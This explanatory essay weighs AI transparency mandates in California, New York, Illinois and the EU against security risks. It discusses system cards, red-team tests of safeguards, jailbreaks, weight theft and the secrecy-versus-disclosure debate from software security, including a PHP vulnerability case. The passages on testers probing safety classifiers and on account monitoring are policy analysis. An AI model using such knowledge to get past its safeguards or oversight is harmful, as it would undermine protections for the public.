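# When transparency requirements for AI models conflict with security against misuse

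## What AI developers must disclose, and to whom

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish or file a great deal of information about what the models can do, how the company tested them and what has gone wrong. Some of this disclosure is voluntary, but disclosure mandates require a growing share of it. A disclosure mandate is a legal or quasi-legal duty to give information to the public, a regulator, a customer or an auditor. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all adopted such mandates between 2024 and 2026, largely out of concern that advanced models could cause or assist severe harm. But people who want to misuse a model may read its published safety documents, and a description that lets outsiders check a defence may also help someone get past it. The severity of this conflict depends first on what developers must disclose, and to whom.

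### A system card and its readers

The best-known disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Parts of it are suitable for any reader. Anthropic describes the training data in a paragraph, says the model's knowledge stops at June 2026, and reports scores on dozens of tests of coding, science and office work. It also reports that, with the live product's extra protections switched off, the model avoided helping with harmful requests 94.67% of the time when given no further instructions and 99.53% of the time when given the standing instructions of Anthropic's chat service. Customers and journalists can use such figures to compare models.

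A regulator would turn to the card's chapter on catastrophic risk. Anthropic sets capability thresholds in advance, then judges whether a new model crosses them. It treats this model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but concludes that the model cannot yet replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop new ones. The card links these judgements to a compliance document that Anthropic wrote for California's law and the EU's code of practice, so an official can compare what the company promised with what it did.

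An attacker might go to the chapter on cybersecurity, where Anthropic outlines how it screens requests, lists the broad kinds of security work it blocks or allows, and reports how outside testers fared against the safeguards. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from the public model alone. Another, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two. The chapter also serves legitimate readers. A security professional whose work keeps getting blocked needs to know what is allowed, and a researcher needs the test results to judge whether the testing was hard enough. Someone with an ordinary account could learn part of this by trial and error, so the harm in publishing it depends on how much more the chapter reveals.

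METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw more than the public did. It received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of staff, and had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Readers of the card get METR's conclusions. METR also drew on another source that it could not disclose, and it noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds.

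The card is typical of its kind. Anthropic replaced the pair in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's review of the newer card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful differences between its account of training and the earlier card's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a public log of corrections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* covers the same model briefly and refers readers to the full card.

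### Models, safeguards and misuse

A model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The first stage of training adjusts the weights using a huge body of text. Anthropic's text came from public websites, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Further training turns the model into an assistant with a particular character and limits. Developers save versions along the way. They often keep a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards for testing, because testers can't measure what a model could do if it refuses their questions.

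Most leading developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Refusal training changes the model's weights, while a safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. A developer may also check who the user is. Much can depend on the safeguards outside the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Vetted people and organisations can apply for Mythos, which loosens some of those safeguards. This arrangement is called tiered access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards,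 and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

The debate is mostly about three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and theft or copying of the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, built working attacks in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, though the test setup left out some of the browser's other defences. For biological and chemical weapons, the usual measure is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and identity checks, and may also remove its refusal training.

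The American mandates aim mostly at a narrower and more extreme range of harms than the misuse that actually occurs. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites cases that Anthropic reported disrupting, including a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards, and guidance software for conventional weapons in Yemen.

### Three state laws on one template

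The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties, including a new audit requirement, do not apply until January 1, 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core regulatory template.

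All three cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes information available to anyone in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is an early legal version of marginal risk, the idea that a disclosure should be faulted only for what it adds to existing sources.

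Each law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, its policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The framework must cover the thresholds the company uses, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, the risks of using its own models internally, and the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The wording of the laws differs slightly. California asks how the developer "approaches" these subjects, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles them.

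Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

Developers must report incidents to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and Illinois also requires copies for its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California and New York shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow, and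 theft of model weights qualifies as a separate category only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft may therefore not have to report it under these laws, at least until someone uses the stolen model to do harm.

Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. New York also requires a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, which developers renew every two years.

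Illinois goes furthest in checking developers' compliance. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a step beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer examines the developer's compliance every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require precautions such as reading on its premises and limits on note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and an edited copy of the audit report.

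### The European Union's code

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers models trained with less computing power. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and start at 10^23 training operations, with extra duties on safety and security above 10^25. The Act states those duties in broad terms, and a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Regulators presume that a company which follows the code complies with the Act.

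Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not listed. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means.

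Under the EU's code of practice, developers give most information to the EU's AI Office and other businesses rather than the public, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out. They give technical documentation to "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on a model, and, on request, to the AI Office. Many open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement. Developers of the most advanced models also send the AI Office their safety framework and, before release, a report on each model justifying the decision to accept its remaining risks. They publish summaries of these documents only "as necessary". CSET criticises this part of the code because it limits how far outsiders can examine a company's safety practices.

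The table lists the main duties, including separate rules on training data in the EU and in California (AB 2013).

| Duty | What the developer discloses | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Risk thresholds, protections, security of weights, incident response | Public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report (same states) | Basic facts and uses; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments and results | Public | At or before release |
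| Incident report (same states) | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short description | Regulator | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Internal-use summary (same states) | Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Regulator | Every three months, or another agreed schedule |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Identity, owners, addresses, contacts | Regulator | Every two years, or on material change |
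| Independent audit (Illinois) | All materials reasonably necessary | Auditor; edited report to the public and regulator | Yearly from 2028 |
| Model documentation (EU) | Technical information about the model | Downstream customers; regulator on request | Kept up to date |
| Safety framework and model report (EU code) | Risk analysis, protections, reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Regulator; summary to the public where necessary | Model report before release, then updated |
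| Serious incident report (EU code) | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures | Regulator | Without undue delay |
| Training data documentation (EU, California) | Summary of the data used | Public | Around release |

### What disclosure is for

The California Legislature gave its reasons for mandatory reporting in the text of the bill. Leading developers had begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Legislature expected mandatory reporting to improve accountability and public trust, and to let the government respond if a dangerous capability emerged.

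A large developer that breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. An attorney general can therefore enforce the commitments a company publishes. Publication also lets outside researchers question whether a developer's tests support its conclusion that a model fell short of a threshold. To inform policy, California's emergency services office must publish anonymised, aggregated information on incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's regulator must do the same from 2028.

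Different uses call for different information. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that benchmark results that help researchers and customers may mean little to investors or policymakers, and that companies should start with the decision a reader has to make. They are concerned with making reporting useful, but their argument also applies to security, because there is little benefit in publishing a detail that only an auditor can use.

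### How much detail the mandates require

Neither these laws nor the EU code requires a developer to publish model weights, the text of a successful jailbreak or the inner design of a safety classifier. The state laws require "summaries" of risk assessments and a "short and plain statement" of an incident, and they let developers redact published documents for security reasons.

A much shorter document than Anthropic's would probably meet California's requirements for a transparency report. The state encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require it. Developers therefore publish much of the system card material that might interest an attacker out of custom or choice, and they might keep publishing it if the mandates were repealed. For the same reason, a developer worried about a particular passage can often cut it and still comply.

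Whether a disclosure requirement conflicts with security depends on what must be disclosed and to whom. A model's release date and supported languages are of no use to an attacker. A published account of how a company protects its unreleased weights is more likely to help one, especially in New York, where the duty to describe those protections "in detail" has not yet taken effect and nobody knows how much detail the regulator will expect. The most detailed material goes to the EU's AI Office and, from 2028, to auditors in Illinois. The main risk with that material is a leak, which depends on how well the recipients protect it.

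## When publishing information helps attackers more than defenders

Cryptographers, soldiers and software developers have long disagreed about whether defenders should describe their defences in public. AI developers and regulators have borrowed many of their arguments. But those arguments were first made about ciphers, minefields and operating systems, and some depend on features that AI models lack.

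### Secrecy as the only defence, and as one layer

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures it and learns its design. Its security should depend on the key, a short piece of information that the users can change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated Kerckhoffs's principle as "The enemy knows the system being used." A designer who follows it asks whether the system would still be secure if attackers understood all of it.

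Rejecting security by obscurity does not oblige anyone to publish everything. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies lessons from computer security to AI, accepts that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers must first work out how it operates. It objects to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because this gives a false sense of security and over time tends to produce weaker designs.

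Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* gives the example of the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. By late 2000, they had been in use for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to their obscure design. That obscurity may have protected the banks, but it also left flaws in place. After researchers published the first attacks, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

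AI safeguards have no close equivalent of a cipher's key. A user can replace a stolen password in a minute, but if attackers learn to predict how a safety classifier behaves, its developer may have to train a new one. This is a reason to keep some details of a classifier private as an extra layer of protection, but not a reason to depend on that secrecy.

### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

How long a defense stays secret depends partly on how often attackers can test it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but one who survives will step around it next time and can tell others where it is. Attackers can probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share the results, so hidden traps protect computers poorly. Surveillance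 is different because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists.

In AI, the broad limits of a hosted model's safeguards are like the pit, since users can find them by trial and error. Monitoring that flags suspicious accounts without alerting their owners is more like the camera, so a developer has a better reason to keep the details of that monitoring private.

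Swire developed these ideas into a general model in 2004 and announced it to a mailing list in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*. The announcement compares the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships", and concludes that both are often wrong. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The AI examples in the table are illustrations, not Swire's.

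| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Illustration from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | A test method that outside researchers can check and improve |
| High | Low | Military | The layout of the systems that store unreleased weights |
| High | High | Information sharing | A working jailbreak |
| Low | Low | Public domain | A model's release date |

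Information that would help both sides is the hardest to handle. The obvious approach is to give it only to defenders, as an army can, because it knows who its soldiers are and can order them to act. Swire argued that publication is more useful when there are many defenders, nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and nobody has the authority to make them fix the problem. A developer whose model runs only on its own servers is closer to the army's position, since it can act for every user. People who run their own copies of an open-weight model are more like the scattered users of a computer program.

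### When openness makes no difference

Openness could also help both sides equally. Anderson argued this in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), using a result from software testing theory. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so the remaining ones are progressively harder to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a security failure is roughly *K/t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code.

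Suppose a company withholds its source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.) For any given set of bugs, an attacker's next attempt is now λ times less likely to succeed. But the defenders worked under the same handicap, so their *t* hours of testing were worth only *t*/λ hours and left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel out:

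*K* / (λ × *t*/λ) = *K/t*

Anderson's theorem assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each bug immediately. Real systems often violate these assumptions, and Anderson presents the theorem as a way to identify which violations matter.

Anderson's team had long dealt with vendors that kept quiet about bugs and issued patches only when publicity, such as television coverage, forced them to. The threat of publication helps, but not always. Anderson describes one vendor that spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame for the flaw.

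A very large number of rare bugs also breaks the symmetry, this time in the attacker's favour. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, so the chance of having fixed the one the attacker found is about one in a thousand. A language model accepts almost any text as input. If its safeguards fail on many rare inputs, it will resemble this system more than the ideal one.

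### Who can use a publication

Research papers can spread methods and tools as well as details of particular flaws. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from software security, and two master's students built their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) responded that AI researchers could not assume those arguments applied to their field.

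Publication most helps attackers who have the skill to apply a discovery but would not have made it themselves, and it makes little difference to those who are more or less capable. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

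More capable AI may change which attackers benefit from publication. An attacker who had a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards would need less skill to exploit a published flaw. The attacker might also find more flaws independently of published work, and would then gain less from it.

Defenders benefit from a publication if a remedy exists and reaches the people who need it. Software developers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse, because a centrifuge design helps people build a bomb but not a better shelter.

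Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can learn from the detector too. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which introduced the article-writing model Grover, found that Grover's fake news became harder to detect when the model had access to the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument is less persuasive for cyberattacks, which often target software that someone can patch.

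They also rejected a common defence of publication, that another group will soon release the same work. If every researcher made that argument, everyone would publish. They suggested that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere is a question of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step test of marginal risk for open-weight models. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six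 incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two kinds of misuse and reached different conclusions. They found that open-weight models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed before, but the new models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and nobody could recall the models. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They said they were assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos 5.1's success at exploiting browser flaws is a good reason to recheck that assumption.

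How much risk a new model appears to add can depend on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total risk would rise by 63%, even though each increase looked small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic.

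The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them if the total risk proves too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects justifying a new open-weight release solely by comparing it with earlier ones. The three American state laws partly avoid this problem because they do not count other AI models as an existing source of information. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

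Even a well-chosen baseline is not enough to decide whether to release something. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their test does not compare benefits with risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

### A worked illustration

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when governments should share information that terrorists could use. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, it found that the effect on security depends on how likely attackers are to know the information already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. Swire's model includes similar factors but ranks them only as high or low, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) observed. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

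Suppose that a share *q* of attackers already knows about a flaw. If defenders keep the flaw secret, it stays open for *T0* days. If they publish it, every attacker learns of it, but it stays open for only *T1* days. Exposure is the share of attackers who know about the flaw multiplied by the days it stays open, so it is *q* × *T0* under secrecy and *T1* under publication. Publication therefore lowers exposure when *T1/T0* is less than *q*.

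The table uses *q* = 0.3, *T0* = 300 and, where a fix exists, *T1* = 60. It also includes coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw before publishing it.

| Approach | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.3 × 300 | 90 |
| Immediate publication | 1 × 60 | 60 |
| Private report, with a fix in 45 days | 0.3 × 45 | 13.5 |
| The same, but 15% of systems stay unpatched for 60 days after publication | 13.5 + (0.15 × 60) | 22.5 |
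| Immediate publication when no fix exists | 1 × 300 | 300 |

With these numbers, immediate publication beats secrecy if it leads to a fix within 90 days. A private report leads to much less exposure than either, even if some users are slow to install the fix. A similar delay after immediate publication would raise its exposure from 60 to 69.

If no fix exists, publication cannot shorten the time the flaw stays open, so *T1* equals *T0* and their ratio is 1. The share *q* cannot exceed 1, so publication cannot lower exposure in this way. In the example, publication more than triples exposure.

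The model omits several factors that would strengthen the case for publication. More attackers may discover the flaw while defenders keep it secret. If the share of attackers who know about it rose steadily from 30% to 90% over the 300 days, exposure under secrecy would double to 180. Some people who read about the flaw will not be able to exploit it. Publication may also deter attackers who see that a defence is strong, put public pressure on a slow company, or warn users to stop using a product until it is safe.

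Other factors that the model leaves out favour secrecy. It counts all attackers equally, although a few may be far more dangerous than the rest, and it leaves out the chance that one published flaw will lead people to others, as happened with the banks' processors. Researchers have disagreed about when to disclose flaws even in software, which is relatively easy to patch. Anderson cites work by Rescorla that favours delaying disclosure, and work by Arora, Telang and Xu that favours either speeding it up or making vendors more liable.

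### How AI models differ from software

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI developer who publishes a model's weights, training data and training process cannot rely on getting the benefits of open-source software, because AI models differ from such software in four ways.

**Difficulty of patching.** A programmer can fix most software flaws by changing a few lines of code. Quick fixes for a language model are unreliable and sometimes hide a weakness without removing it. Retraining the model from scratch is more dependable but very expensive, and even a retrained model may produce unsafe answers. Developers also have no established way to send updates to people who run their own copies, many of whom may have altered the model. These problems make *T1* much longer in the worked example.

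**Harm to third parties.** An organisation that runs flawed software is usually a victim when that software is attacked, so it has a reason to install the patch. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to install an update that would make the model refuse, and the victims may never have used the model. The 15% of systems in the worked example stay unpatched for a limited time, but a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the vulnerable version forever, and other people's updates don't protect anyone from that person.

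Even when a developer publishes a model's full training process, readers must trust that the developer followed it, which reduces what the public gains from seeing it. Users of an open-source program can rebuild it from the published code and check that the result matches the program they received, bit for bit. But retraining a leading model costs too much for almost everyone, and the same data and code would be very unlikely to produce identical weights. Researchers have developed ways to verify how a developer trained a model, but none is yet practical for the largest ones.

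Flaws are harder to spot in AI models than in ordinary code, which programmers usually write so that other people can read it. A model's weights have no clear link to its behaviour, and its training data is too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Zingg and colleagues note that this low interpretability may also make it harder for an attacker to plant a flaw that behaves as planned.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers trying to get past a model's safeguards, mainly because patching is difficult and attacks harm third parties. They acknowledge that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in closed models came from work on open-weight ones, and they expect the balance to change as tools for analysing models improve.

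That conclusion applies less well to a published description of a hosted model. The developer can change a hosted model's safety classifier for every user at once or take the model offline, so *T1* may be short if the developer knows what to change. Publishing a flaw in a hosted model is closer to ordinary software disclosure than publishing weights is.

### The case for openness

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* gives reasons for openness that hold even if AI models are unlike ordinary software. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and someone malicious may find it anyway. Publishing the flaw puts pressure on the company responsible and teaches other designers what to avoid. People also have little choice about using some technologies, including banking systems and algorithms that make decisions about them. Most people cannot judge whether these technologies are safe, so they benefit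 when independent experts can examine the systems.

The paper cites the security technologist Bruce Schneier's point that open-source code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. The second condition is less likely to hold for AI models, but a flaw without a technical fix may still have a practical remedy. A developer who learns before release that a safeguard fails can delay the model or keep its weights private, and a customer who learns of it can choose another product. The customer doesn't need to know how to defeat the safeguard. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes a graded process in which researchers first tell the people who can reduce the harm and later inform the public, and it likewise does not call for the release of every detail.

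## What software security learned from disclosing vulnerabilities

Software developers have spent decades deciding whom to tell about a newly found flaw, and when. That history includes agreed rules, leaks and some careful measurement. Some laws also require companies to report unfixed flaws to a government. These laws are the closest precedent for a disclosure mandate that could itself create danger.

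### Silence, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

A company that learns of a flaw in its product can keep quiet about it. Its customers then cannot tell whether a later version repairs the flaw.

Researchers tired of waiting for companies to act turned to full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once, often with code that demonstrates the flaw. Many posted to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Users who read the list could switch off or shield a vulnerable product that day, but attackers could read it too, usually before a fix existed.

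Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which a flaw is reported privately and published after an agreed delay, called an embargo. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government set up after an internet worm in 1988, became an early go-between. In 2000 it announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the company had a patch. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, began in 2014 with a limit of 90 days. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a timely fix to publish the details, so that users could install the fix before attackers read them. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

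### A coordinated case from report to installation

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, a free programming language. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The case went through every stage of coordinated disclosure, and several went wrong.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that in 2024 a developer fixing another problem noticed the first signs of a fault in how PHP manages memory. Nobody could show a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree, and let the work stall and restart for months. The Foundation calls this delay a structural failure. There was little pressure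 for a decision because few people knew about the fault.

The situation changed on August 11, 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same cause. Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack on August 24. Fixing the fault became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff.

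The embargo then lasted ten weeks, partly because the repair was so large. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, put it at about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. The fix also had to pass through other organisations to reach servers. The project publishes source code, which distributors such as Debian and Red Hat turn into the packages people install (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Those distributors needed the patch early. Large web hosts needed a warning, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare needed time to write rules that would protect sites whose owners were slow to patch. Each organisation told early could protect more users, but telling it also increased the risk of a leak.

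Details of the flaws leaked in the last two days of the embargo. On October 20 the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its working attack, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP's developers brought the release forward by one day but could not release it any sooner, because distributors were still packaging the fix. On October 21 the software supplier Chainguard, which had received the patch under embargo, published corrected software more than six hours before everyone else, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it.

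Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified shipping the patches early. Barnes replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) that those reports did not hold up. Lorenc's claim has some support, since Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). But the PHP Foundation found no working exploit among the samples circulating on the evening of October 20. Even if a few attackers were already active, releasing the patches early to one supplier's customers gave many other attackers a head start.

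The official advisory told operators which versions to install and which settings to change in the meantime. Many site owners had already gone offline as a precaution (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*). Others spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP and how to check that the new version was installed. Mass attacks began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government.

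Installing patches is still the weakest stage. One count found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions that no longer receive updates, though the addresses were not tested for vulnerabilities. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. That is far worse than the worked example, in which 15% of systems stayed vulnerable for 60 days.

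A related but harder-to-exploit flaw became public two days after the October patches and was not patched until November, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. The November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the original fix was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

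### What researchers have measured

Researchers have compared many flaws to try to learn whether coordinated disclosure works better than the alternatives, which a single case can't show. They have mostly studied how fast companies produce patches, how many attacks follow publication, and what difference published exploit code makes.

Disclosing a vulnerability seems to make companies patch it sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that if a company had not yet released a patch, disclosure raised the likelihood of its doing so at any given moment nearly two and a half times. Open-source developers patched faster than makers of closed software, and severe flaws were patched faster than others. The study controls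 for severity, but flaws were not disclosed at random. Some may have become public because they mattered more in ways the records miss, and companies would have hurried to fix those anyway. The data also measure when a patch appeared, not when users installed it or whether it worked.

Project Zero's figures are consistent with that result. The team reported in 2022 that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the vulnerabilities it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Since every company faced the same deadline, the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the deadline and how much from general improvement in how companies handle reports.

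Publishing a flaw also brings attacks. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records of files downloaded by 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find when malicious files known to exploit particular flaws first appeared. It identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks using a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

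The last figure is a maximum for the flaws in the sample, and it measures only the number of attacks, not their damage. A hidden attack on a few chosen targets can do more harm than many crude attacks on patched machines. The method also misses attacks that leave no malicious file on a computer, and it lacks a comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. The 312-day average is still a good reason to be careful with that statement, because a skilled attacker could have used the flaws quietly for months.

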